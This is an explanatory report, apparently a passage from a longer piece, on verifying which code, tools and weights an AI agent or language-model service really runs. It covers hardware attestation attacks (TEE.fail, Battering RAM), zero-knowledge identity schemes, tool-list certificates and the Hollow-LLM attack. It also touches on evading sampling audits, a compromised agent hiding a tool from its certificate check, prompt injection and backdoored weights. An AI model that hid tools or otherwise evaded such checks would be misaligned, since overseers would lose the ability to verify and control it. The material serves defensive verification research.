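The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is running in protected mode, but whoever checks it relies on the processor's enclave to show that the workload is using that GPU. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that protected virtual machines are the trust anchor for Nvidia's system. An attacker can therefore mislead the hospital by pairing a false processor report with a genuine GPU report. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running containers in Intel TDX. One was an interface for a language model.

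### WireTap and Battering RAM

Shortly before TEE.fail, researchers had published two attacks on older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by the same Georgia Tech and Purdue group, also recorded memory traffic and exploited its repetition. TEE.fail extended that work to DDR5. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, instead interfered with the memory, using a device that made two addresses lead to the same location. The attacker could then put old ciphertext where the processor expected other data, and the processor would decrypt it without detecting the change. The device costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven (2025).

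| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the device does | Records traffic | Redirects reads and writes | Records traffic |
| Products attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's GPU attestation indirectly |
| What the attacker gains | An SGX attestation key | Access to SGX memory, and a valid AMD report for an altered virtual machine | Intel's PCK, and private keys used inside protected memory |

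The Battering RAM attack produced a false AMD attestation report without a stolen key. According to Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing*, the researchers recorded the encrypted digest of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while an altered one was starting. AMD's security processor then signed a report that described the altered machine as the legitimate one.

Both DDR4 attacks left open the possibility that newer servers were safe. Keysight noted that neither applied directly to DDR5 or to TDX, which the two teams hadn't been able to test. TEE.fail then showed that DDR5 servers, including those using TDX, could also be attacked.

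### Attacks that Intel and AMD consider out of scope

Intel wrote in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research didn't change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies had already excluded such attacks before the research, and Intel had published the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021.

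Schneier replies that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. Rob Stubbs, a reader of his blog, argues instead that enclaves mainly protect against malicious software on the same machine, and that protection from physical tampering needs purpose-built hardware. Which of them is right depends on who has physical possession of the machine.

The exclusion is reasonable for servers run by a large cloud company. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica report, describes the physical protections at Amazon, Microsoft and Google as extremely robust. An attacker would need to get into the data centre and also control the server's operating system. The cloud company itself could do both, but Rezabek and colleagues argue that the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. That argument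 is weaker if a government orders the company to attack its own machines, and the Ars Technica report leaves open whether a government could do that. Physical security also doesn't prevent software-only attacks, such as the one *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes on AMD's older EPYC Milan chips, which extracts the seed used to derive the key that signs their attestation reports.

Intel advises people who rely on attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't include a rented machine's location. "We don't know where the hardware is," Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Ars Technica. Several blockchain networks let anyone join from anywhere with a machine that passes attestation. On one of them, Secret, all the validating machines shared a master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a different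 key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data.

A vendor suspected of cheating that keeps the server in its own office already has the physical access and operating system control that the attack requires. Excluding physical attacks therefore removes the protection the hospital wanted. The router's operator in Xie and colleagues' design, which also excluded physical attacks, is in the same position. Attestation would still reveal an honest mistake, such as restarting the agent with the June adapter before the hospital had tested it. It would also stop an intruder who had broken in over the internet and couldn't touch the memory. But it can't establish whether a vendor willing to open its server is telling the truth.

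Moving the approved agent to a large cloud doesn't solve this by itself, because the vendor could run the real agent there and still use a key extracted from the office server to sign reports for another agent. Both servers have genuine Intel certificates, so the hospital needs a way to accept reports only from the cloud server.

### Changing the memory encryption

Some Intel processors can detect when someone has altered encrypted memory. Intel states that this integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with P-cores, gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It wouldn't stop TEE.fail, which only has to read the memory.

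To hide the repetition, the processor would have to mix a new value into the encryption with every write. Intel's older enclaves did this, but it is slow when the protected memory is large. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with a microcode update (new low-level instructions for a chip). The researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

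Software can hide some of the repetition. The Ars Technica report, as quoted by a reader under Schneier's post, describes storing a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data so that the encrypted block keeps changing. This doubles the space the data takes up. The developer of the hospital's agent could protect the agent's TLS key this way, but the PCK is in Intel's own enclave, which only Intel can rewrite.

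### Revoking a stolen key

Each Intel server has a different PCK, so Intel can revoke one server's certificate without affecting the others, but someone first has to find out that the key has leaked. Keysight points out that the recipient of a report can't tell whether a stolen key signed it. An honest company that discovers a tampered server can report it, but a vendor that extracted the key to cheat won't report it.

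Revocation by the chip maker may also take time. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* therefore lets the organization that runs a machine publish its own revocation list, so the hospital can stop accepting the machine before Intel or AMD acts.

### Proving who owns the machine

Because there is no quick hardware fix, most of the new defences try to show that someone trustworthy has physical control of the machine. In June 2025, before TEE.fail, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* had already proposed that cloud companies confirm which processors are theirs, or that an independent organization certify a machine's location.

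Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, set out in an IETF draft. Intel has already released software for creating and checking these endorsements. The hospital would use one as follows:

1. The cloud company reads the unique identifier of each of its servers and signs a statement that it owns the server with that identifier.
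2. The hospital checks the agent's attestation report as before.
3. It compares the identifier in Intel's certificate for the server with the one in the ownership statement.
4. It checks who signed the statement and whether the named owner is on its list.

Copying the cloud company's statement wouldn't help the vendor, because the certificate for the PCK from its office server contains that server's identifier. The vendor can't change the identifier without invalidating Intel's signature on the certificate.

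*TEE Anchor* applies the same principle to Intel, AMD and Arm processors and lets any organization issue the statements. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. Sakurai had no Arm server with the necessary features and used an emulator instead.

Rezabek and colleagues use a second security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The cloud company certifies the TPM in each server, and the hospital checks that the TPM and the enclave report the same start-up measurements. This ties the agent to a machine in the cloud company's data centre. The researchers tested the method on Google's cloud.

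| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key for cloud companies | AMD and the cloud company | AMD | Apparently open only to cloud companies |
| POE | The owner, or a company acting for it | Intel | No way to revoke a single statement |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization | Intel, AMD, Arm | The hospital has to judge that organization's physical security |
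| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The cloud company, through the TPM | Intel so far | A TPM report takes about 300–550 ms, and the TPM may have flaws of its own |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organizations that keep a joint registry | Any chip with a readable identifier | Registration may need a witness on site, and members have to vote |

Tampering before a cloud company receives a server, or key extraction after it sells one, can undermine all of these schemes. Sakurai's threat model excludes tampering before delivery, so the company has to trust its suppliers or reset the server when it arrives. Selling a server is risky because Intel's tool makes POE statements valid for five years by default. If the company signs one in June 2026 and sells the server in June 2029, the buyer could extract the PCK and use it with the old statement for another two years. To prevent this, the company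 can reset the server before the sale, which gives it a new identifier, or revoke the certificate that signed the statement. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes.

The hospital also has to choose whose statements it accepts, because the vendor can sign a valid statement for the server in its own office that correctly names the vendor as the owner.

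## Binding keys to code, tools and weights by proof

A vendor that can open its own server can forge a hardware report, so some researchers have designed systems in which the vendor sends a zero-knowledge proof instead. This is a short piece of data which shows that someone carried out a stated computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs, and its strength doesn't depend on who owns the machine.

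Suppose a toy model has two secret weights and computes *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The vendor publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them, much like a digest. The hospital sends the inputs 2 and 4, and the vendor answers 26. The proof shows that this statement is true:

```
there are weights w1 and w2 that match the commitment,
and 2·w1 + 4·w2 = 26
```

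The weights could be 3 and 5, or 1 and 6, and the hospital can't tell which. But the vendor can't use different weights for the next question, because they wouldn't match the commitment.

Software first translates a real program's computation into a very large set of small equations, called a circuit. The vendor's computer then calculates every intermediate value and produces a proof that all the equations hold. Producing the proof takes far longer than running the program, but checking it is quick. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) does the translation automatically, so developers can write ordinary code.

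### The program as the agent's identity

An ordinary certificate names an agent, but a thief who has the private key can run a different program and sign its output. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose treating the program itself as the identity. In their system, BAID, an agent's identifier combines a commitment to its compiled program, a digest of its configuration, its owner's identifier and a name. The owner registers the identifier on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. The agent then proves the following to any service it contacts:

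1. **Owner.** The agent's device photographs the operator's face and reduces the image to 128 numbers. The proof shows that these are close enough to the numbers stored at registration, without revealing either set.
2. **Configuration.** The proof shows that the digest of the agent's configuration matches the registered one.
3. **Work.** For each turn of a task, the proof shows that the registered program processed its inputs correctly and that the previous proof was valid.

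Each proof covers the one before it, so the service only has to check the latest, and nobody can remove or reorder earlier steps.

The agent program calls its language model over the internet. A zkVM proof can't show whether an answer came from the AI company or the operator made it up, so BAID adds zkTLS, which proves that the answer arrived over a TLS connection with a server whose certificate names, say, OpenAI. Like the certificate, this proof identifies the company's address but not the weights that produced the answer.

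Lin and colleagues measured these costs on a computer with an Apple M1 chip:

| Step | Running it | Proving it | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

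The computer took 2 minutes and 42 seconds to prove 73 milliseconds of work. At the same rate, a conversation of 20 turns would take about 13 minutes to prove. That might be acceptable for a large purchase, but Priya wouldn't wait that long to find out where a parcel is.

BAID protects against someone who replaces the program, reorders its steps or fabricates the model's answers. The face check is weaker because its proof shows that two private sets of numbers are similar, but not, by itself, that a camera just recorded one of them. Someone who had copied the agent's configuration could try submitting the stored numbers in place of those from a new photograph. BAID also doesn't stop prompt injection, since a misled agent still runs the registered program.

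### The tool list in the certificate

BAID's program commitment also stays the same when an agent acquires a new tool through MCP. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, from March 2026, addresses this by putting a digest of the agent's permitted tools in its certificate. Suppose the retailer certifies the billing agent with two tools, and someone later connects a third:

```
H(find_order, issue_invoice)              = 5d20...  (in the certificate)
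H(find_order, issue_invoice, send_email)  = b81f...  (computed now)
```

The digests differ, so a service that checks the certificate refuses the agent until a person or organization authorizes the new list. Messages and memories don't affect the digest. The certificate also names the model and limits what the agent can delegate. A subagent can never receive wider permissions than the agent that created it.

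The list contains each tool's name, version, permissions and a digest of its source code. If the code is secret, the digest covers only the public description. The courier could therefore change what `find_parcel` does on its own server, and the billing agent's certificate would still match.

The threat model assumes that an attacker can control the network, take over some agents and add tools to them, but can't take over certificate issuers. Who compiles the current tool list matters because a compromised agent could omit `send_email`. The prototype includes a proxy that checks tool calls on their way to MCP servers, which helps only if the agent can't reach a tool by another route. In a demonstration, the proxy caught all five attacks, including an added tool and a forged certificate.

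These checks are fast because they use ordinary signatures and digests. Verifying a chain of certificates takes 97 microseconds, and all the checks and record-keeping add about 0.62 milliseconds to a tool call that typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. A more private version uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the agent show that its certificate is valid and that it meets a service's conditions, such as using one of several approved models, without revealing its other tools. Checking this proof takes 13.8 milliseconds.

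### Checking the model by repeating its work

The certificate names a model, but a dishonest vendor could still run a different one. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes that an auditor rerun the declared model on a recorded input with the same settings and compare the new output with the original. One measure of similarity is the share of character positions at which the two outputs match.

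The paper tested nine models from seven companies, with settings that should make each model's output as repeatable as possible. Two outputs from the same model matched at 53.8% of positions on average, and outputs from different models at 11.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched itself at 98.7% of positions, but Kimi K2.5 at only 16.9%. An extra word near the start of an answer shifts everything after it, so two nearly identical answers can match at few positions.

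This makes it hard to choose a pass mark. The paper suggests 10% for prose and claims this is above the average for different models, but that average is 11.4%, so a substitute would often pass. The paper's statistical analysis gives a better mark of 14.6%. Even at that mark, the rates of wrongly rejecting the declared model and wrongly accepting another add up to about 43% for a single comparison.

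Repeating the test on many prompts gives stronger evidence. If a substitute passes *n* tests in a row, the auditor can be 99% confident that the share of all prompts on which it would fail is no higher than:

```
1 − 0.01^(1/n)
```

For 50 tests this is about 9%, and for 200 it is 2.3%. If the hospital's agent drafts 1,000 discharge letters a month, 2.3% is still 23 letters. The formula also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of real ones. A vendor that can recognize the tests could use the declared model for those and a cheaper one for everything else.

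If the auditor isn't allowed to read the prompts and outputs, the paper proves only the comparison in zero knowledge, which takes 174 milliseconds for about 1,000 characters. The proof shows that two hidden texts match well enough, but not that the declared model produced the second text, so the auditor has to trust whoever ran the model again.

The paper contrasts this with BAID, which it describes as proving a language model's entire computation in about 120 seconds. But Lin and colleagues describe an agent that calls a remote model, and they prove the agent program's steps and the source of the model's answers.

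### Weights computed from the private key

In August 2026, a researcher at Hokkaido University described an agent whose key and weights can't be separated. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, computes the weights of a small neural network directly from the agent's private key:

```
weights    = HKDF(private key, label)
commitment = H(weights)
```

HKDF is a standard function that stretches a short secret into as many random-looking bytes as a program needs. The same key always gives the same weights, and a different key gives unrelated ones. The network has 416 weights. At each step it takes 5 numbers as input, combines them with 16 numbers kept from the previous step, and outputs 5 numbers.

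The agent runs on a test network of the Solana blockchain:

1. At the start, the agent publishes the commitment with a proof that the weights behind it come from its private key. The proof reveals neither the key nor the weights.
2. At each later step, the agent runs the network and proves that it used the committed weights.
3. It signs the new state with the same private key.
4. The blockchain's computers check the proof and signature, and add the new state to the agent's public history only if both are valid.

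An impostor who substitutes other weights fails at step 4. Suzuki tested such a substitution. The agent ran for 2.36 days, during which the host program restarted twice, and the blockchain rejected none of the agent's genuine steps.

The design still depends on secure storage of the key and on correct software. Anyone who copies the key can recreate the whole agent, since the weights are derived from it. But two copies can't both add the next step to the public history, because each new state has to follow the last accepted one. Whoever runs the host machine can also stop or seize the agent.

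The method doesn't apply directly to a trained language model. Suzuki's weights are random-looking numbers that never change, whereas a language model is useful because training has adjusted billions of weights to fit text. A function that produces random-looking numbers won't produce those weights.

A developer also could not train a model first and then search for a matching key. A 32-byte key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Suzuki's 416 weights contain 15 random bits each, or 6,240 bits in all, so there are 2⁶²⁴⁰ possible sets of weights, and nearly all of them match no key. The mismatch is far greater for a model with billions of weights. Even if a matching key existed, HKDF's design prevents anyone from working backwards from the weights to find it.

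A developer could instead use the key to generate a model's starting weights and then train the model. The final weights would also depend on the training data and every training step, so a service would need a proof of the entire training run. Signing a digest of the finished weights is much easier, but anyone who copies the file can sign the same digest with another key.

| | BAID | *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* | Suzuki's agent |
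|---|---|---|---|
| What the identity covers | Program, configuration and owner | Model name and tool list | Weights of a small network |
| What can change unnoticed | A remote model's weights, and tools added later | Secret code behind a tool, and the model if nobody repeats its work | The host software outside the proof |
| What a thief with only the key can do | Sign messages, but not produce proofs for another program | Use the certificate, if the thief also presents the approved tool list | Recreate the agent |

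### Proving a language model's answers

None of these designs proves which weights produced a language model's answer. Other researchers are working on such proofs, but they require a lot of computation. zkLLM, a 2024 system, proves every operation of a model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove an answer that LLaMA2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, generated in about 10 seconds.

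Baser and colleagues' own method, TensorCommitments, is much faster because it checks only a sample of the work. As a language model runs, each of its layers produces a large grid of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The method works as follows:

1. The provider runs the model, commits to all the activations, and sends the client the answer and the commitment.
2. The client then chooses some layers and some entries within them.
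3. The provider reveals those entries and their inputs, with a proof that they belong to the commitment.
4. The client uses the model's weights to recalculate the chosen entries from their inputs, and compares the results.

The order matters. If the provider knew the choice before committing, it could do only the chosen work correctly.

The proof in step 3 uses a fact about polynomials. Suppose the activations are 3, 5 and 11, at positions 0, 1 and 2. The polynomial *f*(*X*) = 2*X*² + 3 passes through all of them. If the entry at position 2 really is 11, then *f*(*X*) − 11 divides exactly by *X* − 2:

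```
2X² + 3 − 11 = (X − 2)(2X + 4)
```

If the provider claims 12 instead, the division leaves a remainder and there is no valid proof. The client checks the equation at one secret point, without receiving the whole polynomial. The equation is disguised so that neither the client nor the provider learns the point. A one-time setup creates the point, and anyone who learned it could make false proofs. TensorCommitments uses polynomials in several variables, which suit grids of activations and are faster to compute.

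On LLaMA2-13B, TensorCommitments added 98.6 milliseconds of work for the provider, or 0.97% of the time taken to generate the answer. The client's checks took 12 milliseconds, or 0.12%, and needed no graphics processor. In tests with deliberate tampering, TensorCommitments detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC, which compares a fingerprint of the last layer. TensorCommitments also detected 90% of attempts to save money by rounding the weights to four bits.

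Baser and colleagues state plainly that their method doesn't prove the whole computation. Let *p* be the chance that the client selects an altered layer, *r* the share of wrong entries in that layer, and *k* the number of entries it checks. Then:

```
chance that the client accepts ≤ 1 − p × (1 − (1 − r)^k)
```

The formula leaves out the tiny chance of breaking the cryptography. If the client selects the layer half the time, one entry in ten is wrong, and the client checks 20 entries, the provider may escape detection up to 56% of the time. Errors within the permitted tolerance don't count as wrong.

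The client can improve its chances of detecting an attack by concentrating its checks on the layers that affect the answer most, but a provider that knows this will alter the others. When the client always chose the same layers, every attack by such a provider escaped detection, though only 4% changed the output. When the client chose at random, about 20% of attacks escaped, and 11% of all attacks both escaped and changed the output. The researchers recommend mixing the two strategies.

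The client also needs the model's weights for step 4. TensorCommitments therefore suits a hospital that runs an openly available model on someone else's machines, but not one whose vendor keeps the weights secret. The proof covers a model's answer, while the records service receives a tool request from an agent, so the service would also have to confirm that the proven answer contains that request.

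### The Hollow-LLM attack

Full proofs like zkLLM's let the vendor keep its weights secret. The vendor publishes the model's architecture (the number and size of its layers) and a commitment to the weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, July 2026) showed that a vendor can declare a large model, answer every question with a much smaller one, and still produce valid proofs.

In the attack, the vendor embeds a small model in a large architecture, sets the remaining weights so that they have no effect, and then commits to the result. This requires neither breaking the cryptography nor changing the weights after the commitment.

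One way is to add empty layers. Each part of a layer in a typical language model calculates a correction and adds it to its input:

```
output = input + F(input)
```

If all the weights in *F* are zero, the correction is zero and the layer outputs its input unchanged. A vendor with a 6-layer model can therefore add 6 such layers and truthfully declare a 12-layer architecture.

The other way is to widen the layers by repeating their contents. Where the small model has the numbers (1, 5), the large one has (1, 5, 1, 5). Language models rescale these numbers by their average and spread, and repetition changes neither. The vendor repeats the weights to match and makes the final layer use only one copy, so the large model gives the same answer as the small one. This doesn't work with one older method of encoding word positions, but many current models don't use that method.

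The vendor answers questions by running only the small model. If an auditor later asks for a proof, the vendor pads the small model's intermediate values with copies or zeros to fit the large architecture, then proves the result. The proof is valid because the large model would have given the same answer.

Gong and colleagues tested the attack with a small model of 6 layers and a width of 512. The table gives times relative to that model:

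| | Small model, honestly declared | Small model, declared as large | Large model, honestly run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared layers and width | 6 × 512 | 12 × 1,024 | 12 × 1,024 |
| Reading the prompt | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Generating text | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Making a proof | 1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Checking a proof | 1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Proof size | 45.6 KB | 88.3 KB | 88.3 KB |

The dishonest vendor pays to run the small model for every answer, and pays to run the large model only when an audit requires a proof. The auditor can't tell the two vendors apart by their proofs. Response times don't help much either, because the dishonest vendor can add a delay.

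One remedy is to require a proof that the weights aren't all zero, but Gong and colleagues point out that this adds considerable overhead and that a vendor might find non-zero weights that have just as little effect. Auditors could also send unusually hard prompts, or switch off parts of the model to see whether its answers get worse. Such tests make cheating riskier but can't rule it out. Enclaves with attestation are another option, but they have the hardware weaknesses that TEE.fail exposed.

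The attack's practical importance is less clear. The paper's reviewers accepted the construction but doubted the motive, since most customers care about the quality of answers, not the number of weights. If a vendor greatly exaggerates that number, customers may notice the poor answers, while a small exaggeration saves little money. The researchers also knew of no company that sells real-time zero-knowledge verification of language models, so there was no known commercial service to attack.

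The attack also depends on secret weights. A client of TensorCommitments has the weights and could find the empty layers by looking at them.

The size of the model matters little to the hospital. If it has tested the model behind a particular commitment and was satisfied with the discharge letters, valid proofs tie later answers to that model, and any empty layers do no harm. But if it skipped the tests because the vendor declared a large and impressive architecture, the proofs give it no reason to expect good letters. A commitment, like a digest from an enclave, fixes the weights without showing that they are the ones the hospital wanted, so every proof would still be valid if the vendor had committed to badly trained weights or to weights with a hidden backdoor.
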